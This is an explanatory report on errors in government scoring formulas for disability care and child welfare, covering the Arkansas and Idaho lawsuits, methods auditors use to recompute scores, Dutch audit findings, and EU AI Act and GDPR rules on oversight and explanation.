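Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. The formula cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week, and her son brought a federal case on her behalf.

At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had invented the formula, to work out from Jacobs's assessment which group she belonged in. Fries put her in a group with greater needs than the one the software had chosen, and the state's lawyer admitted the mistake. This recomputation check took place at the trial because nobody at the agency had done one earlier.

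The company that supplied the software had used a version of the formula that did not count problems related to diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19 percent of people in the program. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the other version was only slightly better for Arkansas. That is a reasonable argument about which version a state should choose, but Arkansas had apparently not known which one it was using.

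The second fault was that the software did not code cerebral palsy properly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The company's president called it "an error on our part." In internal emails, state officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to compensation, even though the agency had not known about the fault. One official replied that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

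Some of De Liban's other examples concerned the answers that assessors recorded. One assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because the person was an amputee. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could move someone into a group with fewer hours of care, but Fries denied this.

### What the Arkansas courts ordered

According to *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), Jacobs won her claims about notice, the explanation the state must give before it cuts someone's care. She lost her claim that the state lacked clear standards for setting hours, which the judge later called "the core of the case." The state could not reduce her hours until it gave specific written reasons, and it promised to give other participants better explanations too.

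The agency kept using the formula but then began to list the answers that had changed since a person's last assessment. Such a list helps catch an error if, for example, a nurse has wrongly recorded that someone can now feed himself. It would not have exposed the diabetes problem, because a person's answers about diabetes could stay the same from year to year while the software ignored them.

The seven other plaintiffs went to a state court. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the agency had not properly told the public about the formula before adopting it. He barred the agency from using it for anyone until it had followed the correct procedure. The ruling affected about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). That same week, the agency proposed an emergency rule to bring the formula back. Griffen suspended the rule and held the agency in contempt. The state's Supreme Court later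 reversed the contempt finding (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019, on Justia).

Both victories therefore concerned what the state had told people and left open how much care they should receive. Returning to the old system was also difficult. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal official who told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours.

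Richardson and colleagues report that the replacement gave nurses modest discretion and protected some of the people with the most severe disabilities. But it classified about 30 percent of participants as ineligible for any care, although the eligibility criteria had not changed. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who had fought the earlier formula, reports that many of these participants lost care before they had a chance to appeal.

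### Idaho: the "trade secret" in a spreadsheet

Idaho set a yearly budget for each adult in its program for people with developmental disabilities. An assessor interviewed the person and usually a relative or guardian, then entered the answers into a form. The software started from a fixed amount and adjusted it. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) gives the calculation for one woman. The software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before it adjusted for her other needs.

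Around 2011, many budgets suddenly fell. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023) describes a client whose budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor noted that fewer services would make him less independent. Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the budgets. The state's attorneys replied that the method was a "trade secret."

Eppink filed the case *K.W. v. Armstrong* in January 2012, and within weeks the court ordered the state to disclose its method. The method was a set of formulas in hidden cells of a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet. When Eppink questioned officials under oath, none could explain why the formulas had cut some budgets so severely. Each named a colleague who might know, and Eppink described the finger-pointing as going around in circles.

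The state's analyst had used past records to estimate how much people with different needs would spend. Most of those records were unusable:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Collected from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| Left after the state discarded plainly wrong records | About 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Used to build the formula | 733 |

Of the records left after the first discard, 643 had identity numbers that did not match any in the state's systems. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The software rejected another 265 at the last stage because important assessment data were missing, and at the time nobody found out why. The court wrote that 66 percent of the original sample went unused, but that figure is correct only for the records left after the first discard. About 79 percent of all 3,512 records went unused.

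The state argued that the remaining sample of 733 people was still large enough. It might have been if those people were typical of the rest, but the state's own analyst found that the area around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because staff there had changed how they kept records. The judge also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others that nobody had found. Faults in other people's records could cause the formula to give a woman too little even if an assessor had recorded her needs perfectly.

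### Why the court found a due process failure

State officials estimated that the formula would give 10 to 15 percent of participants too little. They responded that the average person spent less than the budget allowed, but this did not help the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small. Staff had previously reviewed individual budgets and raised 62 percent of them. People with low budgets presumably had the most reason to ask for a review, so this figure may overstate the share of all budgets that were too low. The state had abolished this review by the time of the ruling.

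An appeal was much harder to win. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase the state had never defined, and did not have to give a reason for refusing. The officer at a later hearing could send a case back but could not change the budget. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people without family or a paid advocate could appeal, the program manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

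The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires fair procedures before a state takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. To decide what is fair, judges weigh the person's loss against the government's costs, and consider how likely a mistake is and whether another safeguard would prevent it. Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, and that the appeals process could not make up for it.

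Winmill also ruled on a booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities, with prompts such as whether a person "controls bowels during the day." Assessors copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing. Its publisher said that copying would cause financial loss and let people prepare their answers. Winmill decided that the risk of uncorrected errors mattered more, and suggested showing only the relevant pages under a protective court order.

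In March 2016, the judge ordered Idaho to plan regular tests of the formula, define "health and safety," make the booklet available for appeals and ensure that everyone had a suitable representative. Three months later, the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave any member of the public the right to inspect the state's budget methods and the data behind them, but not the booklet.

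### What a recipient knows

A relative who dresses a woman every morning knows whether she can dress herself. The assessor meets her for an interview. An auditor can check the arithmetic in the booklet but not whether the answers describe her accurately. Recipients can also compare one year with the next. If a person's care has fallen by 40 percent and her condition is the same, either the answers or the formula must have changed.

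Jacobs's son could tell from watching his mother that something might be wrong, but not that the software used the wrong version of a formula. Discovering that took a lawyer who knew what to ask for and an expert who could recalculate the result. The expert had no reason to examine Jacobs's case until her family objected.

Fries thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to understand the calculation, and he argued that a complex formula backed by research could distribute care better. He had also advised phasing in cuts and giving staff some room to adjust the results. Eppink thought people have to be able to understand what a machine did. Most recipients probably could not follow a 20-page flowchart, but they could check a plain list of the answers it used, and their lawyers could have someone else check the rest.

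### The price of finding out

Few people could do what these plaintiffs did. De Liban said that at one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. Some of the others may have lost because of a coding error that neither they nor the hearing officer knew about.

The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and over 2,000 hours on the case to win the ruling and reach a settlement. After four years of work, the court ordered the state to pay $400,234 in interim legal fees. Eppink called it "a lucky coincidence" that his clients found him when he had time to help. Jacobs had died by the time the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas awarded $83,787 for her lawyers' fees and costs in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017).

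Lawsuits can also delay repairs. An Idaho manager testified that the state had intended to test its formula regularly but stopped on legal advice because of the case. Under the settlement, the state aimed to replace the formula by 2019. The court later set a June 2022 deadline, which the state missed. The state had chosen a new assessment whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual, although it sold copies online for $130. When the plaintiffs insisted on access, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

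The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for delaying the new system. Winmill accepted that the state had chosen the assessment reasonably, after consulting a group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers, and that nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. He objected that officials had decided on their own to postpone the system. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements." In November 2025, the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* web page still reported no fair replacement.

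During the delay, the settlement let participants keep an older budget if it was higher. The case also sped up at least one later dispute. When disability lawyers in Oregon sued over sudden cuts in 2017, they discovered that the state had written a 30 percent reduction into its assessment software. Faced with the Idaho ruling, Oregon soon agreed to restore everyone's hours, according to Richardson and colleagues.

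### Why families often cannot see child welfare scores

A parent in Allegheny County has less information than the people in Idaho did. She may never learn that a score contributed to an investigation, and neither she nor her lawyer is allowed to see it, according to *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022). European law gives some people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but American child welfare agencies differ in what they disclose. Officials in Douglas County said they would share scores with families who asked. Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted its tool permanently, and a manager there said it would be unethical to withhold them. Oregon kept its scores private.

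Allegheny's officials gave the Associated Press several reasons for withholding the scores from parents. Erin Dalton, who ran the county's human services department, worried that parents who saw their scores might avoid services they needed. This is a serious concern because the tool uses records from public services such as mental health care. But keeping the scores secret may not stop parents from avoiding those services. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents, said clients already asked whether the system was watching them because they had used public assistance, and she could not tell them.

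Bruce Noel, who oversaw the call screeners, was torn about sharing scores because the tool is so complex. But a mother could notice that the county had attached a stranger's jail record to her family without understanding the tool's weights. The county could show her the facts it had used about her without showing her the score. It would have to leave out some inputs about other people, such as a former partner's psychiatric treatment, so she still might not be able to check the whole score.

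When a judge demanded a family's score, the county also resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. A judge might treat a score of 20 as evidence against a parent, when it only ranks the family's risk. Dalton pointed out that both sides in court have lawyers and evidence. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher, replied that the tool affects families earlier, when staff decide whether to investigate, and that contact with an investigator raises the chance of a child's removal. Between 2016 and 2019, when the calculation fault made some scores too high, a family under investigation could not find out whether its score was one of them.

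New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a predictive model since 2018 to identify children at high risk of severe harm, and now has six such tools. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that the agency sees no need for public oversight because the tools only choose cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions. A wrong score used this way is less dangerous than a wrong budget in Idaho, which directly limited a person's care, but it can still bring a family extra scrutiny or leave a child in danger without a review.

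The city does not explain in detail in its yearly disclosures what data the tools were trained on or how caseworkers use them. A 2025 investigation by The Markup found that the original model used 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include the family's neighborhood, the mother's age and earlier contact with the agency, even if investigators found no abuse or neglect. Critics object that many of these variables reflect poverty or race, and that one unnecessary investigation can help justify the next. The agency's audit found substantial variation between racial groups, which it attributed partly to real differences in risk.

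Outsiders can use the list of variables to argue about what the model should count, but a parent needs to see her own entries to find a mistake in them. One variable is whether a parent was abused as a child, and a mother may be the only person who can say whether the city's record of that is true.

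## How auditors check scores against source records

A mother who sees the facts recorded about her may spot a false one, but it takes an auditor with access to many cases to tell whether the same fault has changed other families' scores. The most direct method is to recompute the score. This works only if the agency saved the right information when it first calculated the score, so the agency has to prepare for the check before anything goes wrong.

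### Rebuilding a score

The check has five steps:

1. Each time the program calculates a score, the agency stores the score, every input value, the time, the version of the model and the identity numbers the program used to look people up. It also stores any label that the worker saw instead of the score.
2. An auditor later draws a sample of cases and rebuilds each input from the source records as they stood at that time.
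3. She compares the rebuilt inputs with the stored ones, one by one.
4. She runs the model on the stored inputs and again on the rebuilt inputs.
5. She counts the cases in which the shown score and the correct score fall on different sides of a threshold that affects the decision.

Running the model on both the stored inputs and inputs rebuilt from source records helps auditors locate a fault. If the stored inputs do not reproduce the score the worker saw, the agency may be using the wrong weights or, as in Arkansas, a version of the formula it did not know it had. If the stored inputs reproduce the score but the rebuilt inputs give a different one, the fault is in how the program gathered or computed the inputs.

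The auditor has to rebuild the inputs independently. If she reruns the agency's own query and it is faulty, it may again return zero when records exist. If she looks people up by the identity number the program used, she will miss any records filed under a duplicate number. It is safer to start from a name and date of birth, and to write a new query or read the file.

Suppose an auditor checks 299 reports and finds a wrong input in 20 of them. Technical staff can judge from those 20 how much they have to repair. Correcting the inputs changes the score in 12 cases, and in three the score crosses the threshold for a default, so three families might have received a different decision. A one-point error in a score next to a threshold can matter more than a five-point error elsewhere. In Allegheny County, errors that were mostly small removed the mandatory label from more than two-thirds of the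 reports that should have had it.

Changes made to a file after scoring can cause false alarms. Suppose a screener runs the tool on March 3. A colleague took another call about the family on March 1 but did not enter it until March 6. In June, the auditor counts three reports received before March 3, but the stored input is two. The tool made no error, because the third report was not yet in the database.

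To avoid this, the auditor needs to know both when each event happened and when somebody entered it. She also needs the old values of any entries that staff later corrected, which many databases overwrite. It also helps to rebuild the inputs a second time from the current records. Any new differences come from late entries and corrections, which are not calculation errors but may still have given the screener a misleading score.

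### How many cases to check

If a share *p* of all scores is faulty, the chance that a randomly chosen score is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty score, the chance of finding none must be 5 percent or less. The auditor therefore needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

cases, rounded up.

| Share of scores that are faulty | Cases to check |
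|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an auditor checks 299 cases and finds no errors, she can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of scores are wrong. In an agency that calculates 15,000 scores a year, that could still mean more than 100 wrong scores. At half an hour per file, checking the 299 cases would take one person about four weeks. This estimate also assumes that she recognizes every error. If she misses one in five, she needs to check 373 cases to be equally confident.

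These numbers hold only if the auditor draws each case at random from all the cases. If she doesn't, they can be badly wrong when errors cluster. Suppose a bad software update spoils every score for one week, so that about 2 percent of the year's scores are wrong. A random sample of 299 from the whole year will almost certainly include one of them. But if she saves time by taking all 299 from a single week, she has only a one in 52 chance of picking the right week, however many files she reads. The same problem arises if she visits only one office.

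A random sample can miss a fault that makes every score in a small group wrong. If 0.2 percent of families have records under a duplicate identity number, a sample of 299 has a 45 percent chance of including any of them. The auditor can take extra cases from groups whose scores she has reason to doubt, such as people with similar names or people scored just after an update. She should report those results separately, because the error rate in these groups will be higher than for everyone else.

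### Alarms, overrides and repeated disagreement

A recomputation check takes too long to run every day, but a program can count zeros and missing values every night without anyone opening a file. Suppose 40 percent of reports normally concern families with no earlier report, and the agency receives 250 reports a week. Random variation would usually move the weekly share by no more than about six percentage points. An alarm set at 50 percent would rarely go off by chance, and it would detect a broken query within days if the query affected many families.

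An alarm for sudden rises cannot catch a fault that has existed since the tool's first day. The zeros in Allegheny may have been such a fault. To find one, the agency has to compare live inputs with the data the developers used to set the weights. It also has to store "missing" and "zero" as different values.

Auditors can also review a random sample of decisions, including those in which staff followed the score. Suppose staff overrode 500 recommendations in a year and followed 4,500. A reviewer checks 100 of each and finds faulty scores in ten of the overrides and three of the others. Scaled up to the full year, that is about 50 faulty scores among the overrides and 135 among the rest. An agency that reviewed only its overrides would miss those 135, which are most of the faults. The reviewer should judge each file before seeing the score, or she may defer to it as the worker did.

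The Dutch employment insurance agency, UWV, uses a similar design for a different purpose. Since 2022 it has used a risk scan to select unemployment claims from people who may not be entitled to the benefit because they lost their jobs through their own fault, for example by resigning. According to *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW*, a 2025 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), 70 percent of the files UWV investigates come from the scan and 30 percent from a random sample. Caseworkers hear from both the claimant and the employer, and do not know how UWV selected the file.

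Caseworkers found the claimant at fault in 17 percent of the files from the scan and 5.5 percent of the random ones. This is good evidence that the scan works, because caseworkers could not look harder at the files it had flagged. Still, they found no fault in 83 percent of the people it selected. In every 1,000 investigations, 300 random files yield about 17 cases of fault, whereas another 300 from the scan might yield up to 51. But without the random files, UWV would not know how much better than chance the scan was. The comparison does not show whether the scan's inputs matched anyone's employment records.

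The remaining test is to look for errors where staff often disagree with the score. An analyst groups cases, for example by office, type of allegation or data source, and calculates how often staff depart from the score in each group. If staff override 20 percent of low-risk recommendations overall but 60 percent for families who recently moved from another county, the program may be failing to read the other county's records. An auditor can check this by opening a few of those families' files.

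This search can find a fault that no individual worker has noticed, but it also produces false leads. If the analyst compares 200 groups, about ten will stand out by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so she should check whether a pattern recurs in later data. Staff may disagree with a score because they have information the model lacks, or because they share a prejudice. The search misses wrong scores that staff accept without question.

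### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

National audit offices began preparing to examine such tools before they had encountered many. In 2020, the offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the guide *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, explains that the guide draws on pilot audits and experience with ordinary software, and includes a catalogue for auditors to work from. In *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the UK's National Audit Office acknowledged that its auditors were not finding many decisions that used machine learning.

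The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) tested algorithms in use at nine agencies, chosen partly because they had a large effect on people or seemed likely to cause trouble. Only three met all the basic requirements. According to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), these three matched traffic fines to license plates, checked benefit payments and decided whether people were medically fit to drive. All three were technically simple, so their success is weak evidence about whether an agency can control a complicated risk score.

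According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, the auditors read documents, interviewed staff and noted what they observed during the interviews. At least two auditors assessed each algorithm, and the agencies could respond before the assessment became final. The description of the method includes no test in which auditors recalculated results from people's files. The verdicts therefore concern the agencies' precautions, and an algorithm could pass despite producing some wrong results or fail without producing any.

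The auditors asked whether agencies had what was needed for a recomputation check. They asked how each agency compared input with output to make sure that the processing was correct and complete, and whether it kept usable logs. They found that agencies did not always make the comparison, so a person could drop out of the process unnoticed. In large-scale processing, staff often assumed that everything had worked if there were no error messages. This is risky because a query that fails to find a record may return a zero without any message.

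The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which used an algorithm to handle applications for pandemic support, had not analyzed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. As a result, the auditors could not tell whether it had approved and rejected the right applications. But this algorithm was better than the one for childcare benefits in that it showed officials what to look at in the applications it sent them, such as incomplete or contradictory data. The official then reviewed the whole application.

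The Court of Audit could inspect most of the models and explain roughly how they worked, whereas journalists had needed nearly two years to obtain Rotterdam's welfare model. The exception was an algorithm that checked the quality of passport photographs. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced it under a contract without clear terms, and neither the office nor the auditors could see which variables it used. The office could not verify that the algorithm still worked, or rule out that it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often.

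Six of the nine agencies also could not show that only authorized employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditors left out two risk models, including the one used for childcare benefit checks, because the agencies had already stopped using them. The Court of Audit pointed out that when an agency stops using a model, officials have to check more claims by hand and receive fewer warnings of misuse.

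After the audit, the minister responsible for digital government asked officials in each ministry whether it was safe to keep using the six algorithms that had failed. They said the risks were under control for the time being. Several agencies disputed the findings, and the Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying. Disputes about precautions are hard to settle, and counting the wrong results in a few hundred files would have given both sides firmer evidence.

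### Later audits in the Netherlands and Kentucky

The Court has audited AI every year since 2022, according to two of its auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. A wider survey found that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5 percent appeared in the official public register.

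The audits of individual algorithms in 2025 and 2026 went into more detail:

| Algorithm | What auditors could assess | What the agency lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment risk scan | Results for flagged and random files, reasons for using each input | Adequate control over changes to the algorithm |
| Selection of parents who may need help to avoid large childcare benefit debts | Number of parents contacted, handling of their data | A current privacy assessment, a formal process for changes |
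| Scores for a type of VAT fraud | Decision rules, statistical evidence for most of them | A privacy assessment, performance targets, a formal process for changes |
| Police system for spotting suspicious vehicles | Profiles and the written reasons for them | Records of which alerts officers followed up, and with what result |

Three of the four rows show poor control over changes, which undermines a recomputation check. If developers can alter an algorithm without recording the change, an auditor cannot know which version produced a score six months earlier.

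The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* (2025) covers the VAT tool and the help for parents. Tax specialists compare the companies with the highest VAT scores against their tax returns and public sources before recommending an investigation. This gives honest companies some protection from scores that are too high, but nobody makes the same comparison for fraudulent companies with low scores. The tax authority credits the tool with finding six fraudsters in 2022 and preventing an estimated €522,000 in losses. It had set no performance standard for the tool, so it might not notice if the results got worse. It suspended the tool in January 2021 for breaking privacy law and restarted it a week later, but still had no privacy assessment when the auditors reported in 2025.

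The police system, iTrechter, analyzes data from sensors such as license plate cameras and alerts officers to possible criminal behavior. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (2026) examined how a highway patrol team used it. Officers decide from experience which alerts to follow, and auditors can review decisions to override the system only if someone records them. The police did not track what happened to this team's alerts, so the auditors could not establish how many alerts officers had followed up or how many had led to anything.

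The Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) reproduces the auditors' later answers to questions from parliament. For about half of the profiles they examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. The police also could not always show that the system was secure, because some of its software was out of date. The audit covered the controls on iTrechter but not the cameras. If a camera misreads a plate, the system starts from a false source record, which good controls later in the process will not correct.

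The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (October 2026) had a narrower purpose. Lawmakers had asked their staff to explain how the state handles reports of suspected abuse and neglect and to compile statistics. The report describes the process, including a structured questionnaire that produces a recommended decision. The staff used data and explanations from the department that does the screening.

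The Kentucky study discusses the criticism that the department does not link repeated reports. An auditor could measure this by taking families with several reports and checking how many of them a screener would have found, but the lawmakers had not asked for such a test. Auditors in Illinois went further in 2022 and found the child welfare department's vaccination data unreliable.

### Privacy and trade secrets

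Auditors need personal data to recompute a score because they have to match it to one person's file. Totals like the ones Amsterdam gave journalists can reveal bias between groups, but not a wrong entry in one person's record. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, which simulated audits for unfair treatment of groups, warns that low access can prevent an audit altogether. It notes that financial auditors have a legal right to information, while no comparable bodies exist for AI. A national audit office can partly fill that gap for public agencies.

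An agency can limit the intrusion into people's records and still allow the check. The auditor can read files on the agency's premises and, for each case, take away only the case number and a list of the score inputs that differed from the records. If the law does not allow even that, agency staff can run a program the auditor has written and send back the results. The auditor should still choose the cases and watch staff check some of them, since the people who built a faulty query may overlook the same fault again.

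Sometimes the agency lacks the sensitive data that a test requires. UWV checks whether its risk scan disadvantages people because of their age or sex, but at the time of the 2025 audit it did not yet check for race or nationality. It had begun a pilot with the national statistics office and a government research bureau to work out how to do this.

Deletion rules complicate audits. Pennsylvania erases unfounded reports, so an auditor there should check scores within a few months. Storing a score's inputs also creates a privacy problem, because a log entry of "four earlier reports" still shows that accusations were made after the law requires the county to erase them. One compromise would be to delete the log on the same schedule and keep only a note of whether it matched the file.

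Trade secrecy is usually a weaker obstacle. A company can let an auditor run its model on the stored and rebuilt inputs and see the scores without showing her the code. The source records belong to the agency, so the company has no good reason to keep them from her. If the company computes the inputs on its own computers, the agency needs a contract that requires the company to store them and hand them over.

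The Court of Audit recommends that agencies write such agreements down when they buy or outsource an algorithm, and keep checking that the vendor honors them. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen stress that an agency remains responsible for an algorithm that someone else runs. They also describe an organization where a small team was trying to finish more than 50 privacy assessments. An agency in that position may have the legal right to inspect a vendor's logs but not enough staff time to read them.

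## Laws that require human oversight, and experiments on whether officials can provide it

European law gives regulators and the people being scored some rights to check a risk score. It also requires many agencies to assign a trained person to oversee the scoring tool, but doesn't give that person a right to see the records behind a score. Lawmakers mostly assumed that someone with training and authority would notice when a score was wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption, with mixed results.

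### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of the uses that make a system high-risk, including deciding who can receive public benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim them. It does not name child protection screening, so a European version of Allegheny's tool might fall outside these duties.

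The act also covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output from the data it receives, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. That includes a model trained on past cases, like Rotterdam's, but probably excludes a handwritten rule, such as Michigan's averaging of wages, regardless of how much harm it does.

Article 14 concerns the design of a high-risk system. The company or agency that develops it must make effective oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* web page lists what the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

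- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system

Under these rules, the screener in the invented family's case could override the wrong score of 6. But Article 14 does not entitle her to see the four earlier reports in the file, or the zero that the program used in their place. A developer could display the score's inputs to help her interpret it, although the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example.

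The duty on automation bias is also weak, because a worker can be aware that people trust computers too much and still have only three minutes to discuss a family's case. The act requires a second check only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, so it doesn't require one for scores that affect a family's benefits. Two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

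Article 26 applies to "deployers," the organizations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* web page. A rule like this might have helped in Illinois, where caseworkers received alarming scores but could not refuse a case or pay for more visits.

Deployers must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and "sufficiently representative." This requirement mainly guards against systematic error, since a database that represents a city's population well can still contain the wrong address for one woman.

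The duty in Article 26 that is most useful to an auditor is to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The article does not require the logs to contain every input. If they record only the time and the score, the auditor cannot check the score by recomputing it. Six months is also short, given that Michigan began its first large review of fraud findings almost two years after it launched its system.

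Other parts of the act help auditors examine a system as a whole. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation the act requires. They request it through the authority that enforces the act, which can get it from the developer or the deployer if necessary. The documentation could reveal an unfair input, such as nationality in the Dutch childcare model, but this access does not give them a right to read people's case files.

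The amendment also gives deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when strictly necessary. That could help an agency like UWV, which had not checked its unemployment risk scan for racial bias when the Dutch auditors reported in 2025.

### When the duties begin

The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

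| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 86, on explanations for affected people | August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for new systems on the Annex III list | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for public authorities' older systems | August 2, 2030 |

A welfare office could use an existing risk score until the summer of 2030 without meeting the act's oversight requirements. The rules apply sooner if the system's design changes significantly after December 2027.

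Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* web page, the right applies only to decisions that are based on the output of a system on the Annex III list and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

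The right in Article 86 already applies, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use that right before then.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organizations, argues that explanations under Article 86 of the EU AI Act must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that the right is likely to have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already contains a similar one. This objection is weaker for public risk scores, because the older right covers only decisions made without real human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions an official makes using a score. But an explanation that lists "your declared address" as a main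 element of a decision would help someone find a mistake only if it also included the address the agency had used.

### When a score counts as a decision

The older right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes the decision and protects the person's rights. Public agencies would usually need the last exception.

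The word "solely" creates a loophole, because one organization can calculate a score and leave the formal decision to another. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the inputs or their weights. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

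In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score "plays a determining role" in what happens next. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

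A Verfassungsblog commentary on the ruling (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The behavior of a public agency's staff is therefore important legal evidence. If officials almost never depart from a score, a court has more reason to treat the score as the decision. But a low override rate should not be enough on its own, because officials may have checked each case and found that the score was right.

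### What a scored person can check

A second case concerned what the person being assessed may see. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which seemed to contradict the reason for the refusal.

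An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving her enough information to verify the calculation: the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list other scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. This would have allowed something close to a recomputation check.

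The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the woman the firm had assessed had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The firm did not have to hand over the formula, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be clear enough. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. In the Dutch childcare example, a parent might learn that her score would have been low if she had lived two kilometers from the nursery instead of 80, and would then know to check her address.

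If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. A country cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the person's right of access. The federal judge in Idaho suggested a similar compromise for the assessment booklet.

Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organization is processing about them, whether or not a decision was automated. The CJEU confirmed that one purpose of this right is to let people check that the data are correct. Of these laws, Article 15 comes closest to giving a scored person access to source records, and it is particularly useful when those records are wrong.

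But she has to know to ask. The copy also must not harm the rights of others, so an agency could withhold a former partner's records. National law can restrict access further.

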